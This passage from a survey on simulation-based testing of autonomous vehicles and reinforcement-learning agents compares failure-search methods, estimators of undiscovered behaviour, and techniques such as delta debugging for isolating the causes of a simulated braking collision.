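The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. Suppose one collision requires three hesitations in a row, each with probability 0.2. Its log-probability is 3 × ln 0.2 = −4.8. Another requires a sensor dropout with probability 0.001 and two ordinary steps with probability 0.9 each, for a total of −7.1. The first sequence is about ten times as likely, so it gets a higher reward. If λ is 100, either collision gets a far higher reward than a run that ends safely, so the program can increase its reward by first causing a failure and then finding a likelier one.

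Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced the method around 2015 to test software that keeps aircraft from colliding, and Mark Koren and others later applied it to cars. Lee and Koren also co-wrote the survey. The method is suited to finding the most likely failure, but this reward adds nothing for finding a second failure of a different kind.

### Why searches return the same failure

The same problem affects most searches that reward only danger. If a scenario causes a collision, very similar scenarios usually do too. An evolutionary search keeps the collision as a parent, alters it slightly, and keeps the resulting collision too, so after a few rounds the whole population may descend from one crash.

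*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case with DonkeyCar, a simulated car that drives along generated roads. A genetic search that started from roads on which the car had already failed during training produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of them exactly repeated known failures. The 3.8 new ones showed only about one kind of behaviour. Xu and colleagues suggest that the search never left the failing region around each starting road because their surrogate identified that region too accurately. Less accurate surrogates gave noisier scores, which may have helped the search leave these regions.

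One remedy is to sample failures instead of searching for the worst one. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, note that searches that follow the gradient of a cost function typically return a single counterexample. They instead draw scenarios y with probability proportional to p(y)·e^J(y), where p is the scenario's likelihood and J its severity. If two failure regions are equally severe but one is twice as likely, it should get about twice as many samples, while the other still gets some. They report that sampling found a more diverse and representative set of failures than optimisation did. The sampler can still get stuck in one failure region if the regions are far apart, so they run several copies from different starting points and introduce the severity term gradually.

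A more common remedy is to reward novelty. The program keeps an archive of earlier scenarios and gives each candidate a second score, its distance from the nearest archived one. Some programs also replace the weakest members of the population with random scenarios in every round. But distance between scenarios is only a proxy for how different their failures are. Two collisions, one in 60 mm/h rain and the other in 90 mm/h rain, may be far apart by this measure but have the same cause.

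### Pareto optimisation and the area it misses

When scenarios have two scores, such as danger and novelty, one scenario may be better on the first and worse on the second. Pareto optimisation compares such scenarios without weighting the scores. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of scenarios that no other scenario dominates.

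Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, argue that Pareto optimization is a poor way to map where a system fails. (Sorokin is also the first author of SimFusion.) Suppose a parking car fails whenever it comes within 1 metre of a pedestrian while moving faster than 1 metre per second, and the search minimises the gap and maximises the speed. On a graph of gap against speed, the failures fill an area, but the Pareto front is only a line along the worst edge of that area. A run with a gap of 0.8 metres at 1.5 metres per second is a failure, but one with 0.3 metres at 2 metres per second is worse on both measures and so dominates it, and nothing keeps the search near the dominated run. In general, with m objectives, the failure region has m dimensions and the front has at most m − 1.

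This argument concerns where the search ends up, but the search also finds failures along the way. Sorokin and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that counted every failure from every round. They tested an industrial valet-parking system in a scenario with three parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment when the pedestrian sets off. To learn where the failures were, they ran a grid of 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 scenarios. Of these, 558 (3.6 percent) failed under their broadest definition of failure and 62 (0.4 percent) under their strictest.

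They then gave each method 2,000 runs, repeated ten times. To measure how well a method covered the failures, they averaged the distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure the method had found. A lower score is better.

| Method | Broadest definition | Middle definition | Strictest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.438 |
| NSGA-II with novelty score and random replacements | 0.153 | 0.243 | 0.313 |
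| OMOPSO, which imitates a swarm | 0.106 | 0.326 | 0.451 |
| Random testing | 0.073 | 0.171 | 0.272 |

In one run under the broadest definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random testing found 89, but the 89 covered the failing region better because the 429 lay in tight clusters. The novelty score and random replacements improved NSGA-II, but it still did no better than random testing. Under the strictest definition, the differences between random testing and both versions of NSGA-II were not statistically significant. Random testing also did better in a second experiment, where each method had 1,000 runs to make a program misread handwritten digits.

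In the parking tests, NSGA-II found its first failure after 1.5 to 4.5 iterations on average, compared with 5 to 10 for random testing. An iteration here is probably a batch of runs, since only one random scenario in 250 fails under the strictest definition of failure. A team that needs only one counterexample therefore has a reason to use NSGA-II.

Both experiments favoured random testing in some ways. The parking scenario had only three parameters, so 2,000 runs was a generous budget, and at least 18 percent of the digit images in the reference grid failed. Sorokin and colleagues did not investigate what caused the failures, so the 89 well-spread parking failures might all belong to one failure mode. Their result is about covering a failure region, which only partly overlaps with discovering new failures.

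### Searching with 50 simulator runs

Several recent studies test agents trained by reinforcement learning because training produces a log of thousands of practice episodes and whether the agent failed in each. Biagiola and Tonella's tool INDAGO trains a small neural network on this log to predict the probability of failure from a scenario's settings, then searches for settings where that probability is high. It needs to simulate only the final candidates.

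In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) extended INDAGO into INDAGO-Nexus, which also rewards scenarios for differing from those it has already selected. They tested a parking agent, a walking humanoid robot and the DonkeyCar driver, with 50 repeats. To count distinct failures, they grouped failing runs with similar recorded movements.

| Agent | Distinct failures, INDAGO-Nexus (median) | Distinct failures, INDAGO (median) |
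|---|---|---|
| Parking | 7 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 1 |
| DonkeyCar | 5.5 | 3 |

On parking, INDAGO found more failures, 14.5 versus 10, but they were more alike. The DonkeyCar result varied widely between repeats, with a median of 5.5 and an interquartile range of 6.

The rule for picking a scenario from the Pareto front matters as much as the diversity score. INDAGO-Nexus did well on parking when it picked the knee point, the scenario with the best trade-off between predicted failure and diversity. When it picked the scenario with the highest predicted failure probability, it found only 3 or 4 distinct failures, fewer than plain INDAGO. Bartlett and colleagues did not compare the method with random testing, so their experiment can't show whether Sorokin's objection applies to it.

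Xu and colleagues did include it when they tested their own method, DreamTest, on the same three types of agent in 2026. INDAGO's network is trained only on each scenario's settings and whether the agent passed. DreamTest also uses the step-by-step record of what the agent observed and did to train a world model, which can predict how an episode would unfold in a new scenario without running the simulator or the agent.

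At each imagined step, the model predicts the chance that the episode ends there and the chance that such an ending is a failure. DreamTest multiplies the two chances and adds up the results across steps. Suppose an episode has a 20 percent chance of ending at step 1 and otherwise ends at step 2. If the chance of failure is 90 percent for an ending at step 1 and 10 percent for an ending at step 2, the score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. DreamTest averages this score over several imagined episodes and uses it only to rank scenarios, because the model was trained on extra failures and its scores are not true probabilities.

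Each method submitted 50 scenarios to the simulator, with ten repeats. Xu and colleagues counted only novel failures, meaning those whose settings did not match a failure in the training log.

| Agent | Best search with DreamTest | Best search with another surrogate | Best of the remaining methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 5.7 (INDAGO-Nexus) |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |

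DreamTest's lead over other surrogates was statistically significant for parking and DonkeyCar but not for the humanoid, and it depended on the search algorithm. With a genetic algorithm on parking, INDAGO's simpler network did slightly better than DreamTest, 11.2 to 10.1. On DonkeyCar, DreamTest did best with the simplest search method, which scores 3,000 fresh scenarios and runs the top 50. This method found 12.2 novel failures in 4.8 behavioural groups, while the genetic search got stuck on its replays.

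Gaussian processes did poorly in this comparison. Using the same ranking method, they found 1.3, 7.6 and 6.7 novel failures. But these scenarios had 24 to 47 parameters, and the researchers fitted the models only once, on pass/fail labels. The loop described earlier, with few parameters and a refit after every run, should suit a Gaussian process better.

Random testing found 0.5 novel failures on parking, close to the 0.7 expected in 50 tests given that 1.4 percent of the logged scenarios still failed with the finished agent. On DonkeyCar, random testing found fewer than one failure, even though 12.8 percent of the logged roads failed on a rerun. At that rate, 50 random roads would give about six failures, close to the number the best rival surrogate found. The randomly generated roads may have been easier than the logged ones, in which case the surrogates' advantage over random testing depends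 partly on which roads the tester draws from.

The budget of 50 also excludes the 5,099 to 12,000 episodes in the training logs. An agent that learned in simulation already has such a log, but the braking team would not have one if its system did not learn that way. The budget also excludes the time needed to train the world models, which is 20 minutes to an hour for each of the ten in the full version.

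### When random testing keeps up

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents that seldom fail. They trained four agents and ran 100,000 random tests on each, recording between 56 and 226 failures per agent. They measured how many tests each testing method needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 repeats.

Their own method, PRT, uses no surrogate. It spreads tests evenly but starts with the settings a person would expect to be hardest. For each parameter, it looks for the value farthest from those already tried. If the range runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the farthest point is 1, at a distance of 0.3. The middle of the largest gap, 0.5, is only 0.2 from its neighbours. The rule therefore favours the ends of each range, where most of these tasks are hardest. If the hardest setting lies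 in the middle, the tester remaps the range to put the middle first.

| Method | Balancing a pole | Landing a spacecraft | Driving up a hill | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

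Random testing needed fewer tests than all four rival methods on the pole and landing tasks. Three of the rivals, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and QD, look for runs in which the agent earned little reward. In the pole task, every successful run earns exactly 500, so reward doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. In the landing task, some safe landings earn low rewards and draw the search away from the crashes. In the hill-driving task, low-reward runs surrounded the failures and led MDPFuzz straight to them. Before choosing a method, a tester can run a few dozen random scenarios and see whether the margin varies among the passes.

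PRT's advantage depends on a correct human guess about what is hard. On the hill task, Lin and colleagues expected failures with the car starting near position −0.5, but most lay near −0.3, and PRT needed more than four times as many tests as MDPFuzz. On the humanoid, PRT's lead over CureFuzz and QD was not statistically significant. For the braking team, the obvious hardest corner is a running pedestrian at night, in heavy rain, with a fully blocked view. The car struck someone in exactly those conditions, so PRT would probably have found the collision early. The same guess would help little in finding cases where the car brakes for shadows on a sunny day.

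MDPFuzz's result on the hill task also took more than 96 tests. The method needs data before it can start, so the researchers first gave it 2,000 random scenarios that the agent had passed, and the count of 96 excludes them. At 56 failures per 100,000 tests, a tester who ran 2,000 random scenarios would expect to find about one failure.

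## How can testers estimate what remains undiscovered?

A search that has stopped finding anything new may have found nearly everything, or it may be stuck. In *STADS*, Marcel Böhme (2018) ran a fuzzer called AFL on a program that decodes JPEG images, and counted the different paths that the inputs took through the code. Shortly before the sixth hour, the count seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. Then it jumped, and by the twelfth hour it had reached 4,944.

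The time since the last discovery is also a poor guide. After 12 hours, AFL had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path. After 24 hours, it had gone only 31 seconds, although Böhme estimated that new paths had become about nine times rarer.

Stopping rules based on recent progress, such as WM-Cov's tolerances, need to allow for such plateaus. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, describes a simple rule of this kind, which stops a fuzzer once it finds fewer than, say, 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes. A long enough plateau would trigger this rule too early.

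### The Good–Turing estimate

The number of kinds of outcome that have occurred exactly once is a better guide. Suppose the braking team draws 200 random runs from the operating distribution and sorts the results into kinds, such as a smooth stop, a hard stop or a brief touch of the brakes for a reflection. It sees nine kinds: four occur many times, two occur twice and three occur once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next random run shows a new kind is

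f₁ / n = 3 / 200 = 1.5%

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of runs. To see why this works, set one run aside and check whether the other 199 include its outcome. They do for 197 of the runs. The remaining three would each have been a surprise if they had come last.

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the idea to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher. Turing's colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953, and ecologists later used it to judge how many species a survey had missed. Böhme applied their methods to testing, treating each run as a captured animal and each kind of outcome as a species. These are his figures for the JPEG program:

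| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

If no run has failed yet, any failure would be a new kind of outcome, so the chance of a failure can't exceed the chance of something new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore treats the Good–Turing figure as an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error. If all nine kinds of outcome the braking team saw were passes, that bound would be about 1.5 percent. But the figure is an estimate and can be too low, and it covers only failures that the team's checks can detect.

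Ecologists also estimate how many species remain unseen. A common formula is f₁² / 2f₂, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. For the braking team this gives 9/4, or about two unseen kinds. If the next run repeats one of the kinds seen twice, f₂ falls to 1 and the estimate doubles to 4.5, even though the team has seen no new kinds.

After AFL had run for 24 hours, the formula gave an estimate of about 107 unseen paths, but AFL found roughly 300 new paths over the next six days. Böhme recommends treating such estimates as lower bounds, because some behaviours appear only after a condition that random inputs almost never meet. He compares this to a survey of the world's rain forests that leaves out Madagascar and so misses the species found only there.

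These counts are hard to check because nobody knows how much of a large real program is reachable. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test the estimators on generated programs whose true totals are known. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test a proposed rule for when to trust them, which is to wait until as many items have been seen once as twice. In theory, from that point on there should be no more unseen items than items seen once, but the proof quoted in the paper covers only the case where all items are equally likely. AFL had not reached that point after 24 hours, when it had seen 95 paths once and 42 twice.

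### What counts as a new kind?

The Good–Turing estimate depends on how finely the team sorts its results. If the team records every stopping distance to the nearest millimetre, almost every outcome is unique and the estimate is close to 100 percent. If it records only passes and failures, 200 passes give an estimate of zero. Biologists have a similar difficulty sorting species, and Böhme cites a study in which experts were right only 60 percent of the time when asked whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee.

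A single run can also show several new things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, imagine a program in which, after 99 runs, four pieces of code have been reached exactly once. The 100th run enters a rarely used part of the program and reaches about a thousand new pieces. The Good–Turing figure jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is too large to be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reached at least one piece of code that no other run reached. Three of the 100 runs did, so their estimate is 0.03.

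Researchers tested the original and corrected estimates on eight real programs with random inputs. For the database program SQLite, the actual chance of reaching new code fell to one in 1,000 after an average of 6.4 minutes. The corrected estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes, while the original took almost six hours.

Lee and Böhme also compared the estimates with the measured chance of finding a new bug in four programs. Even the corrected estimates were roughly 40 to 350 times too high. They erred on the safe side because most new behaviour in these programs was harmless.

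### How adaptive search distorts the estimate

Good–Turing assumes the tester draws every run in the same way. Suppose that after its 200 random runs, the braking team makes 100 more in conditions almost identical to those of an earlier hard stop, and all 100 end in hard stops. The estimate falls from 1.5 percent (3/200) to 1 percent (3/300), although the team has learned nothing about other conditions.

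A method that never repeats itself raises the estimate instead. If every run shows a different kind of outcome, the estimate stays at 100 percent until nothing is left to find. Böhme says his framework does not apply to such methods.

Estimates based on AFL's early runs understate what later runs will find. AFL keeps each input that reaches new code and makes variants of it, so one discovery makes related discoveries more likely. Ten minutes into the JPEG test, AFL had covered 70.5 percent of the program's statements. One of Böhme's formulas predicted that coverage would reach 71.7 percent after five more minutes, but it reached 83.3 percent.

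In 2018 Böhme found that this bias faded as discoveries slowed, and he judged the estimators' performance promising. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found, however, that estimators designed for random testing substantially understated the risk in adaptive campaigns. A tester who trusted them might have to run a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

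The 2021 study proposed two types of corrected estimator, and Lee and Böhme tested both on their eight programs. The first type, which uses only the runs made since the last discovery, gave estimates at least 100 times too low on every program. The second makes a separate estimate for each input that AFL uses as a parent, then combines them. Its estimates were typically about 70 times too high, or about 30 times with Lee and Böhme's correction. Overestimating wastes testing time, but underestimating could lead a team to stop while serious failures are still easy to find.

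The braking team could avoid this bias by reserving some runs for random draws and applying Good–Turing only to those. With only 30 random runs, though, the estimate is coarse, because each kind seen exactly once adds 3.3 percentage points. It also tends to be conservative, because the adaptive runs may have found some of the kinds that the random runs missed.

### Counting runs for known failure regions

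*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) starts with a map of where the unseen outcomes lie, which Good–Turing does not require. It then calculates how many random tests are needed to find a failure of each requirement.

Testers can treat estimating what remains undiscovered as a coupon collector's problem, in which a collector buys packets that each contain a random coupon until the set is complete. With five equally common coupons, this takes 11.4 packets on average. In testing, each run is a packet and each requirement it violates is a coupon. A run can violate several requirements or none.

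Chi and colleagues study mathematical models of protocols and other systems with uncertain settings, such as how often a network loses messages. For any choice of settings, a program called a model checker calculates whether each requirement holds. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model checker on a sample of settings and fit a polynomial to the results for each requirement.
2. Allow for the polynomial's error by flagging every setting where the requirement might fail. These settings form a candidate region.
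3. Estimate q, the probability that a randomly drawn setting falls in the region.
4. Find the smallest number of random tests, k, that brings the expected number of undiscovered regions down to a chosen target.

One random test misses a region with probability 1 − q, so k independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)^k. For M requirements, the expected number of undiscovered regions is the sum

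(1 − q₁)^k + (1 − q₂)^k + … + (1 − q_M)^k

Expected values add whether or not the events are related, so the tester doesn't need to know how the regions overlap. The tester can also multiply each term by a severity weight between 0 and 1, but the sum is then a weighted score rather than a count.

Suppose the braking team has mapped three failure regions with probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and its target is 0.1.

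| Random runs | Chance of missing the 0.20 region | Chance of missing the 0.10 region | Chance of missing the 0.05 region | Expected number undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.349 | 0.599 | 1.055 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.122 | 0.358 | 0.492 |
| 46 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.094 | 0.102 |
| 47 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.090 | 0.097 |

The team needs 47 runs, mostly because of the smallest region. If a fourth region had a probability of one in 2,000, like the rare collision considered earlier, the team would need about 4,600. But if the team didn't know about that region, the formula would still give 47, with no sign that this was too few.

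### Errors in the map

The polynomial may also misplace the edge of a region. For each requirement, Chi and colleagues add to the sum an ε, which is an upper limit on the probability of true violations outside the candidate region. If ε is 0.01 for each of the three braking regions, the total after 47 runs is 0.127, and the team needs 53 runs to get below 0.1. If ε is 0.04, the three errors alone add up to 0.12, so the team would have to improve its map before any number of runs could meet the target.

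This addition doesn't deal with regions that are too large. Candidate regions include some safe settings by design, so a run can land in one without violating anything. If only half of the 0.05 region fails, each run has a 0.025 chance of finding a failure there, and the team needs 91 runs. Chi and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version, which confirms each hit with the model checker and replaces q with a lower bound on the probability of a confirmed violation.

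They used the stricter version in their main experiment, again with a target of 0.1, on ten families of models with 28 requirements in total. They also repeated the random testing 64 times and recorded the average number of requirements that had no confirmed violation after 10 tests.

| Family | Requirements | Certified number of tests | Certified limit on number undiscovered after 10 tests | Observed average after 10 tests |
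|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRP (file transfer) | 2 | 10 | 0.077 | 0.016 |
| Consensus | 3 | 9 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| Crowds (anonymity) | 2 | 10 | 0.078 | 0.000 |
| EGL (contract signing) | 2 | 9 | 0.053 | 0.016 |
| FireWire | 4 | 11 | 0.101 | 0.047 |
| Herman (self-stabilisation) | 2 | 10 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| Leader-Sync (leader election) | 2 | 10 | 0.081 | 0.000 |
| NAND (fault-tolerant circuits) | 2 | 10 | 0.085 | 0.000 |
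| WLAN | 4 | 13 | 0.204 | 0.062 |
| Zeroconf (network set-up) | 5 | 13 | 0.189 | 0.094 |

The observed averages were all below the certified limits. The budgets of 9 to 13 tests are small because violations were common, with lower bounds of 0.246 to 0.340 on the confirmed violation probabilities. Chi and colleagues drew the settings uniformly from a chosen range, so the budgets do not reflect how often real networks meet those settings.

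Certification took far more evaluations than the tests did. To obtain the lower bounds, the researchers drew 256 fresh settings for each family and checked every requirement at each one, which took 512 to 1,280 evaluations per family. They relied on this check because their fitting procedure lacks the theoretical guarantee on ε. In 27 of the 28 cases, the check found no violation outside the candidate region, which put the upper limit on ε at about 0.03.

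A team with 300 simulator runs would have only 44 left after checking 256 settings. It would also have already found the failures, because a lower bound above zero requires at least one violation in the sample. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a tester who only wants one counterexample per requirement can search the candidate regions directly. Testers can use their certificate to plan how long random testing must continue to reach a given level of discovery.

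The model checker gives an exact answer for each setting, but in a driving simulator a car may pass on one run and fail on the next under the same conditions. The braking team would therefore have to multiply each region's probability by the chance that a run there fails.

### Novelty and harm

After its 200 random runs, the braking team can estimate that the next one has roughly a 1.5 percent chance of showing a new kind of outcome. This estimate doesn't measure how bad that outcome would be. It would be the same whether the unseen outcomes were all slightly firm stops or included a collision with a child. It also doesn't show whether there is one unseen outcome with a probability of 1.5 percent or fifteen with a probability of 0.1 percent each.

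The team should examine the three outcomes seen only once before running more randomly drawn tests. In one run, the car braked briefly for a reflection without causing harm, but on a brighter or wetter road it might come to a full stop in front of the car behind.

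## How do further runs isolate the causes of a known failure?

The braking team still has to explain its one collision, which occurred when the pedestrian was running at night, in heavy rain, with the view fully blocked. To repair the system, engineers need to know which of these conditions were necessary and where the failing region ends, such as how much rain it takes to cause a collision. They also want to know whether the same mistake recurs on other streets, because the repair has to work beyond the original scenario.

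### Resetting one condition at a time

Suppose for now that the simulator is deterministic, so repeating a scenario always gives the same result. The team makes four runs, each resetting one factor to its most benign level and leaving the other three unchanged.

| Light | Rain | Sight lines | Pedestrian | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **day** | heavy | fully blocked | run | stops |
| night | **none** | fully blocked | run | stops |
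| night | heavy | **open** | run | stops |
| night | heavy | fully blocked | **slow walk** | collides |

Night, heavy rain and the blocked view are each necessary here, because the car stops when any one of them is missing. The pedestrian need not be running, because the car also hits a slow walker. These conclusions depend on the levels the team tried, so dusk or light rain might still be enough for a collision.

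Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, define a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have occurred. They explain that proving a condition caused a failure requires a new run without that condition to see whether the failure goes away, and that no analysis of the original run can replace this experiment.

### Delta debugging

Four runs are enough for four factors, but a failure late in a long drive may follow thousands of events. Delta debugging removes events in groups. It needs one passing case and one failing case, and treats the differences between them as a set of changes. Cleve and Zeller's version works as follows:

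1. Split the changes into two halves and test each half by itself. If one half fails, discard the other and start again.
2. If neither fails, split the changes into smaller parts. Test each part alone, then test everything except that part.
3. Whenever a smaller set fails, continue with that set.
4. Stop when the parts are single changes and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

The remaining set is 1-minimal, meaning that the failure no longer occurs if any single change is removed. Removing two at once might still leave a failure, and ruling that out completely could require testing every subset.

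With n changes, the method needs about log₂ n tests at best and n² + 3n at worst. Cleve and Zeller used it on a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed, and cut the page from 896 lines to one in 57 tests. A harder case was an update to the debugger GDB that contained 8,721 edits. Most subsets of the edits didn't produce a working program, so those tests neither passed nor failed. Finding the one harmful edit took 470 tests, or about 25 hours. Grouping the edits by function reduced this to 97 tests and about four hours.

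The method is a poor choice for the braking collision. If it started from a daytime run with no rain, an open view and a slow walker, it would test 12 of the 14 remaining combinations before reaching the same answer as the four resets.

### Failures that recur only some of the time

Many simulators and systems are not deterministic. If the collision recurs in half of all repeats, a single pass after resetting the rain is weak evidence, because the car would pass half the time even if the rain made no difference. Five passes in a row are better evidence, because without an effect from the rain they would occur with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Repeating each of the four resets five times takes 20 runs.

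A rarer failure needs many more runs. If it recurs in one of every ten repeats, there is a 59 percent chance of seeing five passes in a row even if the reset changed nothing. Lowering that chance to 3 percent takes 33 passes. Doing this for all four factors would take 132 runs, more than half of the team's remaining 240. The team should therefore repeat the original collision first to see how often it happens.

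A single collision after a condition is reset shows that the failure can happen without that condition. But the condition could still make the failure more likely. Rain, for example, could raise the collision rate from one in ten to one in two. When outcomes are random, the team has to compare rates instead of only asking whether a condition is necessary.

Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted delta debugging to this problem. Their basic version runs every shortened test 30 times. It accepts a shortened test if the target failure recurs at least about as often as before and statistical tests detect no difference in the failure's measured characteristics. For example, if the original test failed in 15 of 30 runs, the shortened test must fail in at least about 12 of its 30. A shortened test that still fails half the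 time would fall short of that by chance about one time in ten. Valle and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of characteristics may have little power when few runs reproduce the failure.

Their faster version continues after a single run that looks like the original failure and postpones the 30 repeats. If the repeats later show that the failure no longer occurs, the program returns to an earlier, longer test. They compared the two versions on 14 tasks: six for an industrial elevator system, three for a small rover and five for a robot arm. The faster version saved a statistically significant amount of time on six of the 14 tasks.

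In one illustration, the rover leaves its track at the 17th of 20 recorded positions. The program drops the positions after the failure and restarts the rover closer and closer to that point, until only positions 14 to 17 remain. In the elevator experiments, shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals. Valle and colleagues attribute such gains to removing parts of the run that add incidental randomness. But shortening a test may hide an earlier cause, because the rover starts from an exact position that it previously had to reach by itself.

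### Using the runs already made

A team can rule out some causes before making any new runs. Suppose that before the braking team found the collision, it had made only the nine runs that cover every pair of levels, and the car had passed them all. The colliding scenario contains four single conditions, six pairs, four triples and the full set of four, so there are 15 possible causes. If a cause always produces a failure, the team can rule out anything that also appears in a passing run. That removes all four single conditions and all six pairs. It also removes the triple of night, blocked view and runner, because the car passed that combination without rain. The four remaining possible causes all include heavy rain.

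*MaLT* (Ji, Mak and colleagues, 2024) assigns each suspect combination a probability of being a cause. The tester first gives each single condition a probability, and the program multiplies these to get a starting probability for each combination. At 0.1 per condition, a triple starts at 0.001 and the full set at 0.0001. Before the collision, the chance that at least one of the four suspects was a cause was about 0.0031. After it, each triple has a probability of 0.001/0.0031, or 32 percent, and the full set has about 3 percent.

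The team now replaces the runner with a slow walker. If the car collides again, night, heavy rain and a blocked view explain both collisions, and the probability of that triple rises above 99 percent. If the car stops, the result rules out that triple, and the probability of each of the other two rises to 48 percent.

Ji and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing the next run. It treats missing a real cause as worse than suspecting a harmless combination, and picks the run expected to most reduce the total risk of both errors. The rule was still under development in 2024. *BayesFLo* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that a desktop computer finished the probability calculation within a minute for a system with 15 factors and six failed runs.

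The weak point is the assumption that a cause always produces a failure. If the true cause produces the collision only half the time, a single passing run with that cause present sets its probability to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. The team would need to repeat passing runs before using them to rule out causes.

### Finding the boundary

To find how much rain it takes, the team can search outward from the failure. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs*, step away from a failing input until a test passes, then halve the step and turn back. If the collision occurred at 60 mm/h and the first step is 16, the runs might go like this:

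| Rain (mm/h) | 44 | 28 | 12 | 20 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | collides | collides | stops | collides | stops | collides |

Six runs place the boundary between 16 and 18 mm/h. Searching in both directions along each of four numerical factors takes eight such sequences, or about 48 runs if each takes six. Adding diagonal directions raises the total to 24 sequences. Huang and colleagues assume a single failure region with no dents or holes. If the car also fails in a separate band of light drizzle, where the wipers stay off, this search could miss it.

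Another method, described in Mullins's dissertation *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, searches the whole parameter space for performance boundaries, where a small change in the test causes a large change in the vehicle's behaviour. It uses statistical models to predict where these boundaries lie and to help choose the next tests. Naval testing facilities used the resulting software to find conditions that trigger faults in unmanned underwater vehicles.

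Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, divide the parameter space into regions where the car will probably pass, will probably fail, or could do either. Their tool, GUARD, fits a Gaussian process to the safety margins and runs the scenario with the highest value of

h = βσ − |μ − γ|

where μ and σ are again the predicted margin and its standard deviation, γ is the margin needed to pass, and β is a weight set by the tester. The score is high near the predicted boundary and where the prediction is uncertain. With γ = 0 and β = 1, a scenario with a margin of 0.3 ± 0.5 metres scores 0.2 and beats one with a margin of 3 ± 3, which scores 0. With β = 2 the order reverses, 3 against 0.7, and the tester explores the less familiar region instead. A certain failure, with a margin of −4 ± 0.1, scores badly either way.

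They tested a driving program in ten types of scenario with five parameters each, using 1,000 runs per type.

| Method | Space classified as pass or fail | Failing space correctly identified | Predicted passes that were really failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| All pairs of levels | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

GUARD's map was much better than the others but still missed about 41 percent of the failing space. The comparison may also overstate its accuracy, because Tu and colleagues built their reference results by interpolating between points on a fine grid, which produces the kind of smooth surface that a Gaussian process fits well.

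A map in five dimensions is hard for an engineer to use. In *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, Aliashrafi Jodat (2026) learns readable rules from the tests. For the braking system, a rule might be "fails at night with a blocked view when rain exceeds 17 mm/h". One of the thesis's methods saves simulator time by running a scenario only if its predicted margin, allowing for error, could be either a pass or a fail. Other methods use regression models to place new tests near the pass/fail boundary.

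### When causes interact

Resetting one condition at a time can miss a cause when either of two conditions is enough to produce the failure. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian whenever the view is blocked and it is either dark or raining heavily, and the original collision happened with all three conditions present. If the team changes only the darkness to daylight, the car still collides because of the rain, and if it removes only the rain, the car still collides because of the darkness. Neither condition seems to matter, although resetting both would prevent the collision. Delta debugging would return one sufficient set, such as heavy rain with a blocked view. If engineers repaired only that case, the car would still collide on dry nights when the view is blocked.

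Testing every combination of the original and benign levels avoids this problem. Four factors need 16 runs, two of which the team has already done, but ten factors need 1,024.

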